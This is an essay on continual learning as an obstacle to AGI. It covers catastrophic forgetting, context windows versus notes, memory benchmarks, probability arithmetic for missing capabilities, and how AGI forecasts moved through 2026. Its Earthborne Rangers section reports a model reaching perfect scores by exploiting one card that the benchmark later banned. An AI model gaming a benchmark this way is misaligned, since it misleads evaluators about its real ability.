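Memory is a stronger candidate than video for the skill that holds back human-level AI, because several well-known people cite it as their reason for expecting AGI later. They argue that language models lack continual learning, the ability to gain lasting knowledge or skill from experience after training ends. In 2026 several research groups began to measure this ability directly. The best systems now improve somewhat with experience, but they do it by rereading old text or taking notes.

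### Three places to keep a fact

After six months of answering customers and scheduling deliveries for a furniture maker, a person would know that one hotel only accepts deliveries before nine, that the oak supplier's quotes leave out tax, and which complaints the owner wants to handle herself. A language model doing the same job could keep this knowledge in its weights, its context window or external notes.

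The weights are the numbers that the developer adjusts during training. They store what the model has learned about oak, tax and polite apologies, which it can use without looking anything up. But the developer normally fixes the weights before the assistant is deployed, so they contain nothing about the hotel.

The context window is the text the model can take into account at once, such as its instructions and today's emails. The assistant can act on anything in it straight away, including a correction the owner made a minute ago. But if the job produces 50,000 tokens a day (an invented figure), a window of a million tokens is full after 20 working days, about five months too early. Many systems then replace the older text with a summary, a step engineers call compaction, and lose whatever the summary omits.

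External notes are files or a database that the assistant can write to and search. They have practically no size limit and survive the end of a session, and the owner can correct them. They only help if the assistant wrote down the right thing and later looks for it. A fact like "Hotel: before nine" is easy to write down, but it is much harder to write down how the owner can tell from an email that a customer is about to cancel.

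### Why developers don't update the weights every night

The obvious way to give the assistant that kind of knowledge is to keep training it on each day's work, but training on new material can destroy old knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and that modern language models still have the problem.

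Training a program on a new example can make it wrong about an old one. Suppose a program predicts delivery times by adding 2 weeks if an order uses custom wood and 2 weeks if it is large, so it correctly predicts 4 weeks for a large table in custom wood. Then a small stool in custom wood takes 3 weeks. Training on the stool alone raises the number for custom wood to 3, so the program now wrongly predicts 5 weeks for the table. Setting the numbers to 3 for custom wood and 1 for size would get both orders right, but the stool isn't large, so training on it never changes the number for size. A language model has billions of such numbers, and each can affect many different answers.

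IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three kinds of remedy, which would work as follows in the toy program:

- Replay trains on old examples along with new ones. Training on the table and the stool together leads to 3 and 1.
- Regularization limits changes to important weights. If the number for custom wood can only rise to 2.5, both predictions are wrong by half a week.
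- Dynamic architectures add capacity for new skills. A third number, one extra week for stools, gets both orders right, but the program grows with every exception.

People also forget, but usually gradually. According to Transformer, this is because the brain has separate systems for fast and slow learning. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes slowly, more like an artificial network. Language models have no equivalent of the hippocampus.

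Even without forgetting, nightly training would be expensive. A developer can serve the same weights to all its customers, but an assistant that learns each firm's habits needs separate weights, or at least a separate add-on, for each firm, and someone has to check that each update hasn't broken anything. Gabe Goodhart of IBM points out that people trust today's models partly because a model that worked yesterday should work today. A model that keeps changing could behave differently for different users, which also creates security problems.

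Feedback is scarce too. The furniture maker's owner might say that one letter "felt cold" and never mention it again. A good human assistant would work out what was wrong and write the next fifty letters differently. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It usually needs many attempts and a reliable way to score them, but the company's letters to hotels aren't scored.

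### The case for later dates

The best-known version of the argument comes from Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to use language models for jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips, and rated their work five out of ten. He came to expect AGI later because the models didn't improve with experience. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things themselves, but he could teach a model only by rewriting its instructions.

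Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes. He also reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, often undid an improvement after compaction because the summary left out why it was made.

Patel therefore thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had told him that companies could automate white-collar tasks within five years even without further progress, by collecting data on each task. The two disagree about whether a job is a collection of tasks that a company can train an AI to do in advance. The furniture maker's assistant could learn invoicing from such data, but no training set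 covers this owner's customers.

AI developers pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that either models will soon learn such things on the job, which makes the practice pointless, or they won't, which means that AGI isn't imminent. But the practice might not be pointless even if every copy of a model could teach itself Excel, because a developer might prefer to train the skill once and give it to all of them. The spending shows that models can't learn cheaply on the job today, but not how long that will last.

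Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, became the best-known source for a ten-year estimate in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought AGI was at least a decade away, but Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, notes that the decade referred to agents that work like an employee or intern. According to *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025), he had watched about 15 years of predictions, thought the remaining problems were solvable but hard, and said that averaging it out "just feels like a decade to me". Because his estimate is an experienced researcher's overall impression, not a calculation from the difficulty of continual learning, it adds little to the specific case about memory.

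The forecasts that do concern learning on the job differ by up to ten years.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | A satisfying solution to continual learning | 2026 |
| An author of AI 2027, June 2025 | Even odds that AI learns on the job like a person | End of 2028 |
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds of the same | 2032 |
| Patel, December 2025 | Human-level continual learning, 5 to 10 years after a first version in 2026 | About 2031–2036 |

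Patel gave the later range in an essay on Dwarkesh Podcast. That range roughly surrounds his earlier date, so he hadn't clearly changed his mind. According to Transformer, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with him about the problem, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei said it was probably "not as difficult as it seems".

### A test on which memory scores zero

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the same concern. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI on ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human intelligence. Each ability is weighted 10%, so a system that passes every test scores 100%.

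| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

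Working memory covers what a system can retain during a task, including the content of a film it has just watched. Retrieval covers how well it uses knowledge it already has, and both models scored zero out of the four points available for avoiding made-up answers. Storage is the ability that the furniture maker's assistant needs. In one storage test, the system meets several fictional people and must recall which of them is the botanist after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. In another, it must still follow a user's writing preferences a week later without a reminder.

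A trend in an average can mislead when one component isn't improving. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, so a straight line through the two totals reaches 100% in early 2029. But both models scored zero on memory storage, so a straight line through those scores stays at zero. The total can't pass 90% until someone finds a way to store memories, and neither line can be used to predict when that will happen.

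The zero also depends on the test's rules, which require testers to ask the questions in a new session with external tools switched off. A model with fixed weights then has nowhere to store the botanist's name, so it fails however capable it is. Hendrycks and colleagues chose these rules deliberately, because they regard long contexts and searchable notes as "capability contortions" that hide a missing ability. They think long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and won't scale to work that builds on weeks of experience.

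That may be right, but a test without notes can't show it. The furniture maker's assistant could do its job perfectly with a well-kept notebook and presumably still score zero. But it could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which only concerns how well AI does each occupation's tasks. So someone who expects notes to work well could forecast an early date for the institute's AGI and a much later one for AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it.

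The equal weights have also drawn criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system can make up for having no memory by being fast, since 90% on speed earns nine points whatever it scores on storage. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this, saying that other weights could be reasonable and that a system with a total of 90% but no storage would still have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores.

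*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) tries to correct the total score by using a geometric mean, so that one very low score pulls down the whole result. GPT-5 scored 100%, 0%, 25% and 50% on the four parts of working memory. The ordinary average is 44%, but the paper gives a geometric mean of 1.9%. A true geometric mean would be zero, so the calculation must replace the 0% with a small positive number, apparently 0.0001%. Using 1% instead would give 19%. The result therefore depends heavily on an arbitrary choice, as does the geometric mean of odds in the expert surveys.

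With an ordinary average, any strength can make up for any weakness, while with a geometric mean it hardly can. Whether a long context can really make up for missing storage depends on the work being done, so it can't be settled by choosing a formula for averaging test scores.

### Why workarounds might be enough

Many jobs need much less learning than Patel's podcast does. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel in 2025 that something other than learning usually limits AI on useful tasks. At the time, AI couldn't match a person given three hours for a programming problem, and he thought this was mainly because of poor planning and confusion. Time horizons on METR's tasks have kept growing since then without any solution to continual learning, which supports his view.

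However, these are self-contained tasks for newcomers to a project, so they hardly test the ability that Patel thinks is missing. The growth shows that AI can do much longer tasks as a newcomer, but not how the furniture maker's assistant would compare with a person who has worked there since the spring.

Greenblatt also disputes that people learn fundamentally differently from AI. He thinks they mostly notice when something went well or badly and adjust, which resembles reinforcement learning. AI is worse at judging its own work and needs more examples, but it is improving on both. For Patel's podcast tasks, he thinks fairly simple extra training would probably work, and that companies just haven't made it easy to use.

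The AI 2027 author who expects a solution by the end of 2028 is counting on AI to speed up AI research. A solution that would otherwise take until 2032 could then arrive in the same year as an AI that matches the best programmers. Developers might begin by retraining a model every week on what it did at work, then every day, and find a more elegant method later. This argument assumes that AI can automate research before it can learn on the job. If good research depends on months of experience with what has failed in a particular laboratory, AI would have to learn on the job before it could speed up research this much.

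Notes have one practical advantage over updated weights. Developers replace their models every few months, and a new model can read the old one's notes. If the furniture maker's assistant had stored its experience in its weights, the owner would have to choose between keeping an outdated model and training the new one from the beginning.

### Measuring learning across a series of tasks

To test continual learning, researchers have to separate what a system learned on the job from what it could do already. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, do this by running each system twice. In one run it keeps its experience from task to task, and in the other it starts each task fresh. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that experience delivers:

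gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, the gain is 15/60, or 25%.

The benchmark covers six kinds of work, including sales forecasting, poker and disease outbreaks. In one of them, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels, and it scores higher if it needs fewer searches. After 20 questions, the database's tables get new names, so the system has to discard some of what it has learned. The table shows selected results with 95% confidence intervals.

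| How the system keeps its experience | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stays in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which saves facts and retrieves relevant ones | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Everything stays in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
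| Notepad that the model rewrites | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model rewrites | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping everything in the context window beats systems built to manage memory. It did beat the notepad and the playbook, but Mem0 produced the same gain as the full context when both used the same model. Mem0's overall score was lower, though the margins of error were wide.

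These results partly support both sides. Both models did better with the full context than with the notepad, which fits Patel's complaint that summaries lose something important. But the gains show that models can learn from experience in their context without any change to their weights. Each series of tasks is short, with 90 radio scans in the longest one described, so nearly all of a system's experience may fit in the context window, though six months of furniture orders would not.

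The systems learned little on half of the benchmark. They improved most clearly at sales forecasting and mapping radio channels, while the best system hardly improved at poker, programming in an unfamiliar codebase or the outbreak studies. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback. The furniture maker's assistant would make the same mistake if it kept sending lorries before nine after the hotel had changed its hours.

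A gain of 25% is relative to the same system starting fresh, and nobody has shown that a person could reach the maximum score. The figure therefore doesn't mean that AI learns a quarter as much as a person.

### Learning a board game

Epoch AI has tested people as well as AI. Its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a benchmark in which a system plays a complex and fairly obscure card-based board game ten times. The score is the number of objectives completed, out of 21, in the better of the last two games. The system's context fills up several times during each game, so it has to take notes to keep specific information.

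Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported little evidence of learning, with the best models showing no improvement across 30 games and scoring far below expert humans.

Epoch measures learning by comparing a system's result after ten games with its result in a separate run of only two. In July the differences were zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with the longer run in one setting, and other leading models reached two or three more. Models took notes in both months, so the improvement must come mainly from better models and changes to the test, not from a new kind of memory.

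GPT-6 Astra also performed better on average than the median human player. The 13 people who completed the experiment could spend up to 60 hours on the game, and the best reached all 21 objectives. A stronger model may play well from the start, so a high score doesn't show that it learned. Epoch calculated learning differently for humans, by comparing each person's last two games with their first two, so the human and AI learning scores aren't directly comparable.

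Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one powerful card, which Epoch has since banned. Epoch wants to measure how well a system learns the whole game rather than whether it finds "one weird trick". The ban is reasonable, but finding the trick may also have been a kind of learning, and the best human player used it too.

An outside audit in July found that the models filled their notes with irrelevant stories and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested making the models reorganize their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it wants to test whether the models do this unprompted. The benchmark therefore probably understates what a well-designed assistant could learn.

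Extra practice stopped helping, which is the most discouraging result for the workarounds. Epoch tried runs of 18 games, then dropped them because they cost much more and made little difference. People may need dozens of games to master Earthborne Rangers. If notes kept at work have the same limit, the furniture maker's assistant would learn quickly in its first weeks and then stay at about that level.

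### Changing the model after release

Neither benchmark has tested systems that update their own weights, so nobody yet knows whether they would do better. Researchers are working on several ways to update weights, including test-time training, which adjusts some of them while the model is in use. Asawa and colleagues note that tests of these methods usually measure how well a model predicts text, absorbs new facts or does a new task. Such results don't show whether an assistant gets better at its job from one month to the next.

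Google's Nested Learning, announced in 2025, divides a model into parts that change at different speeds, a little like the brain's fast and slow systems. IBM reports that a prototype called Hope beat standard models at predicting text, common-sense reasoning and finding details in long documents. Goodhart says the results don't solve forgetting, though they suggest that spreading updates over different timescales can reduce it.

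Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more confident. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas from an algorithm he helped develop. He has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so he has an interest in being right. Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik expect to need a larger redesign. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* describes their March 2026 proposal for a system that learns by watching and by acting, with a separate controller to manage the two.

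Douglas's forecast of a satisfying solution in 2026 therefore looks likely to fail, although a company could have a method it hasn't published.

### Evidence that would settle it

Evidence about learning over longer periods is still missing. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) extends the series to 100 subtasks in each of five fields and lets the AI save reusable skills after each subtask, but an office worker completes far more than 100 subtasks in six months. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests whether an AI that runs machine-learning experiments benefits from its earlier projects, which bears directly on the AI 2027 author's argument.

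A workplace trial would be more convincing. The furniture maker could hire a person on the day the assistant starts and, in the seventh month, give the same work to the person, the assistant, and a fresh copy of the assistant that has no notes. The owner would judge the results without knowing who did what. If the assistant did as well as the person and clearly better than the fresh copy, notes and long contexts would be enough for that job. If it only matched the fresh copy, it would have learned nothing useful. If it fell further behind the person each month, Patel would be right about the cause.

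One successful trial wouldn't show that the workarounds are enough for every occupation. An assistant can reread the written record that office work leaves, but much of what a nurse or an electrician learns is never written down. Trials in jobs with poor records would test the workarounds hardest, and AI would have to pass them to qualify as HLMI.

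## Why one hard task can delay the whole forecast, and how forecasters have moved their dates

Trouble with video or with learning on the job delays human-level AI only if the definition of human-level AI requires those abilities. If a definition requires every capability on a list, AI doesn't reach human level until it has the last one, however early it gained the others.

### The last capability to arrive

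Suppose human-level AI still needs five capabilities: understanding video, learning on the job, handling objects, planning a month of work and noticing its own mistakes. A forecaster thinks each is 80% likely by 2035. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Human-level AI might then seem about 80% likely by 2035 too. But if the five are independent, so that progress on one is no guide to progress on another, the chance that all of them have arrived is the product of the separate chances:

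0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

If they aren't independent, the separate chances only set limits:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n have arrived) ≤ the smallest p

Five forecasts of 80% are compatible with any chance of human-level AI from 0% to 80%. The chance is 80% if the five capabilities always arrive together or not at all. It falls to 0% if no two are ever late together, because the five 20% chances of being late then add up to 100%, and one capability is always missing.

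The same reasoning works for dates. Suppose each capability arrives after a random wait that averages five years, with the same chance of arriving in any month however long people have already waited (an exponential distribution). While all five are outstanding, the first takes only a year on average. The next takes another 1.25 years, then 1.67, then 2.5, and the last takes five:

5 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 11.4 years

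Now suppose learning on the job turns out to be harder, with an average wait of ten years. The other four take 10.4 years on average, and there is a 41% chance that learning is still missing at that point. If it is, it takes another ten years on average, so the expected wait is:

10.4 + 0.41 × 10 = 14.5 years

The forecast has slipped by about three years, although the outlook for the other four capabilities is the same as before.

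Good news has a much smaller effect. If one capability turns out to take 2.5 years on average instead of five, the expected wait falls from 11.4 years to 10.6. Even if that capability arrived today, the expected wait would be 10.4 years. A forecaster who thinks of human-level AI as a list of required capabilities should therefore move the date much more after one bad surprise than after one good one.

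### When the list is misleading

Changing the assumptions makes a large difference to both the wait and the slip.

| Assumption | Expected wait, all five average 5 years | Expected wait, one averages 10 years | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five required, independent | 11.4 years | 14.5 years | About 3 years |
| Any four of the five are enough | 6.4 years | 7.4 years | About 1 year |
| All five required, but research on the last one goes twice as fast | 8.9 years | 11.0 years | About 2 years |
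| All five required, with one shared cause | 5 years | 10 years | 5 years |

The second row is closer to the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which allows a system to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. HLMI requires success at every task, so a single hard task can delay it much more.

A workaround can also remove a capability from the list. If good notes are an adequate substitute for lasting memory, only the other four capabilities matter and the wait is 10.4 years, which is shorter than it was before anyone discovered the problem.

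In the third row, AI with four of the capabilities helps researchers find the fifth. That help removes the whole delay, since 11.0 years is slightly less than the original 11.4. AI can only help this way if research doesn't depend on the missing capability.

In the last row, all five capabilities depend on the same thing, such as more computing power, so they arrive together and human-level AI comes much sooner. But if one of them always takes twice as long as the rest, it arrives last, and its delay still moves the date back by the full five years.

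All these calculations assume the forecaster knows the list, which nobody does. A forecaster who has already allowed for an unknown obstacle shouldn't add more years just because it has now been identified.

### Other causes of delay

Dates can also slip when no capability is unusually hard. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the planning fallacy. In a 1994 study by the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students predicted that they would finish their theses in an average of 34 days, but they took an average of 56.

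People who predict somebody else's project are less prone to this optimism. This fits the record of AI forecasts. Company leaders tended to predict dates that were too early for their own products, while outside panels usually expected slower progress on benchmarks than occurred.

Driverless cars show how rare situations can delay the end of a project. In 2004 DARPA, an American defense research agency, offered a prize for driving about 140 miles across a desert without a human, and the best vehicle covered a little over seven. A year later, five vehicles finished a similar course. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience driverless cars within five years. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened fully driverless rides to the public in some suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 and to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024,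 about three and nearly seven years later than Brin predicted.

A self-driving car encounters red lights and lane markings constantly, so its developers have plenty of data on them. They have far less on a mattress in the fast lane, or on a police officer waving traffic through a red light. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then pulled over to the side of the road, as a car usually should after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

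When failures are rare, it also takes a long time to show that a system is ready. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven. To be 95% confident that a driverless car is at least as safe, a developer would need about 300 million miles without a death, because a car with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without one (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05).

The comparison with self-driving cars suits jobs in which a single mistake can be disastrous. It is less apt for programming, where a person can usually discard a bad result and ask for another. Waymo also partly worked around the problem by operating only in areas it has mapped in detail and having remote staff available to guide its cars. Self-driving arrives years earlier if the definition requires a car to drive well only in Phoenix rather than on every road.

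Forecasters may also misjudge which tasks are hard. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform as well as adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement. The usual explanation for this contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, is that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement, so people use these skills without effort and don't notice how complex they are.

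Recent results partly fit the paradox. Models now do very well on research mathematics, while most of those tested on intuitive physics in 2025 performed at chance. Researchers in the 2023 survey had expected something closer to the reverse, since five of the six tasks they put last were research or mathematics. Ordinary conversation is an exception to the paradox, because it comes easily to people and language models also handle it well. The paradox is a reason to suspect that some tasks are hard, but forecasters can't use it to work out how many years to add.

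A forecast can also slip because a benchmark tested less than people thought. METR's staff already knew that an expert may finish a task up to ten times faster than the newcomers whose times the benchmark uses. Naam finds a larger gap in the companies' own data, and estimates that the AI 2027 scenario overstated the length of real research tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. If that length doubles every four months, a forecaster who had taken the scenario's numbers to describe real work would have to add more than two years to the forecast, even with no change in AI.

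Finally, progress may slow because its inputs grow more slowly. 80,000 Hours argues that the AI industry has grown quickly by taking chips, electricity and technical staff from other uses, and that little will be left to take by about 2032. The next step up might then require spending $1 trillion to train a single model. This slowdown could lengthen other delays. If progress ran at half speed after 2032, a technical problem that would otherwise have pushed AGI two years past that point would push it four years past instead.

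### Always twenty years away

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. They looked at 95 dated predictions and found that more than a third put AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This is a real cluster, though most of the predictions fell outside it. They also came from many different people, so the cluster doesn't show that anyone kept moving a date back.

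Forecasting the same wait every year isn't always a mistake either. If the chance of human-level AI arriving is 3.4% every year, the median arrival date is 20 years away today and will still be 20 years away next year if it hasn't arrived by then. Someone who thought that AI depended on one unpredictable breakthrough could reasonably give that answer for decades. Someone who thinks progress is measurable would find it much harder to defend, because each year's progress should shorten the wait.

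The AI Impacts surveys are a better test of the joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away, since they asked researchers nearly the same question several times. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024, so the surveys as a whole don't support the joke, although the last figure is close to twenty.

### Shorter and then longer in 2025

Expected dates moved much earlier after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. In January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was probably three to five years away.

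By the end of the year, many people had moved their dates later. According to 80,000 Hours, they had hoped that training on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, would also make models better at messier work. Models improved a great deal at mathematics and code but still couldn't reliably book a flight or organize an event. A senior employee of an AI company said he had moved his own AGI date later because this seemed to rule out one route to very fast progress.

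Analysts also suspected that much of the improvement from reasoning models was a one-off. More than two thirds of it seems to have come from giving the models longer to think. A developer can go from no thinking time to a minute, but the world doesn't have enough chips to go from one minute to 100 for everyday use.

The list of discouraging signs also included continual learning and the contrast between impressive demonstrations and modest effects at work. The presenter of the 80,000 Hours episode admits that he isn't very confident in this explanation, which is mostly an account of a mood. Few of the people involved published a date both before and after the mood changed.

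80,000 Hours reports that the median date for the first general AI system, on the stricter of Metaculus's two questions, slipped 28 months, from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later. The median was already July 2032 in February 2025, so nearly half of the slip may have come in the first weeks of the year, when people were still excited about reasoning models. The passing of the year also explains some of the slip. If forecasters had given AGI the same chance in every future year, a year without it would have moved the median by twelve months.

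The median forecast on the question about weakly general AI hardly moved over a longer period, going from October 2027 in February 2025 to September 2027 in October 2026. So the forecasters who added more than two years to their forecasts on the strict question weren't expecting AI to stall in general. They may have grown more doubtful about the strict question's extra tests, such as assembling a model car, but Metaculus doesn't ask for reasons.

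### Two forecasters over several years

The AI Futures Project has published a more detailed record of its forecasts than any other group. Its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median AGI forecasts that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave from 2018 to January 2026, usually with a reason. By AGI they mean AI that can match or beat the best human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. The last row of the table applies the shift of about a year and a half that they announced in April 2026.

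| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 (since December 2022) | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024–January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
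| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's early dates are rough. Lifland inferred the 2070 date from a 30% chance by 2040, and the November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. Kokotajlo's move from 2070 to 2030 therefore partly reflects a change in what he was forecasting.

Lifland's early revisions had several causes. In 2021 he gave less weight to forecasts of early AGI because he thought people who expected it soon were more likely to go into AI safety. A year later he moved his forecast ten years earlier after badly underestimating progress on MATH and MMLU. He attributes part of his mid-2024 move to spending time around people with earlier dates. He may have heard good arguments from them, but groups can also come to agree on a wrong answer this way.

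Kokotajlo and Lifland both pushed their forecasts back during 2025. In February Kokotajlo cited an argument about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work, and said a slowdown in pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) had probably shaped his intuitions. By November he said things were going somewhat slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 after corrections to the group's forecasting model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He moved again, to 2035, after early results from a new forecasting model. 80,000 Hours reports that the old model had left out a way that AI research gets harder as easy improvements run out, and that including it added one to two years.

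Neither blamed memory, video or any other missing skill for these slips. In August 2025 Kokotajlo said he broadly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt's latest forecast, which was also mainly about the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) finds no particular reason to expect much faster progress over the next two years. It cites the year's results on software tasks as evidence that fairly fast progress will last longer.

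The passing of time can't explain all of the delay in Kokotajlo's forecast. In January 2025 his median was about two and a half years away. If he had assumed the same chance of arrival each year, his median would have moved one year later by January 2026, but it moved almost three and a half years.

### The 2034 headlines

When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. In January 2026 it was December 2030, so it had moved back by about two and a half years. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, October 2026) incorrectly reported that he had moved it from 2027 to 2034 in January 2026.

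The 2027 date comes from the scenario summarized in *Introducing AI 2027*, in which AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year, but it was not his median. Several newspapers compared that most likely year with a different statistic, the output of a new model run on median assumptions.

The AI Futures Project website showed results based on Lifland's assumptions by default, but the project says that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror presented them as Kokotajlo's. Lifland's median for AGI was January 2035, so a headline attributing a 2034 forecast to him would have been nearly right.

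Voss's article also gives 2034 as the date for AGI in its headline but as the date for superintelligence in its text. The article was out of date too, because by October the project had already moved its forecasts earlier twice.

### Earlier again in 2026

The first of those moves came in April. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They moved their dates mainly because AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. METR's new results led both to shorten their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

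Part of Kokotajlo's revision was a judgment that no benchmark result could confirm. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. This shortened his forecast by 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, much of the remaining disagreement between him and Lifland is "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents leads.

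Other forecasters were surprised too. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026, when the longest 50% horizon METR had measured was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and the forecaster predicted 24 to allow for faster growth. By March, METR had already estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

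Two of the obstacles from 2025 also began to look smaller. Thinking time became much cheaper. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI first passed the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-1 at about $4,500 per question and matched that result a year later for $11. Models also got better at working on their own because Anthropic trained them directly on such work. The general improvement people had hoped for from mathematics never came, but developers got some of the same abilities another way.

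In February, 80,000 Hours still doubted whether AI progress had sped up. AI might only have become useful enough for many workplaces to adopt it, which can feel like an acceleration even if the improvement is steady. It also warned that the mood had probably changed more than AI had, as in 2025.

The next update from the AI Futures Project, in August, moved the dates only slightly earlier. The group also clarified that its forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it. The group had been unclear about this before, and its members had made different assumptions, so a small part of the apparent change since January could come from the new assumption. The assumption also makes the forecasts harder to check, since a date may be missed only because somebody slowed development.

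The largest change came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given about even odds of this happening before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. The group gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

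Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model gave a chance of under 4% that AI would be speeding up progress by as much as they now estimate. They haven't settled on an explanation, and they published quickly, with a warning that there might be errors. Several simpler extrapolations in the same post give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but most of them rely on data from the same company, so they aren't independent confirmation.

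thezvi agrees with the direction but puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He also complains that many people were making up for revisions they should have made months before, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. If he is right, the jump in November overstates how much was learned that month.

Metaculus forecasters also moved their dates. In October 2026, their median forecast for general AI was November 2030, three years earlier than their forecast in January and eight months earlier than at the start of 2025. The forecast had moved later during 2025, but that delay was fully reversed before METR published its assessment.

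### A skeptic and a long forecast

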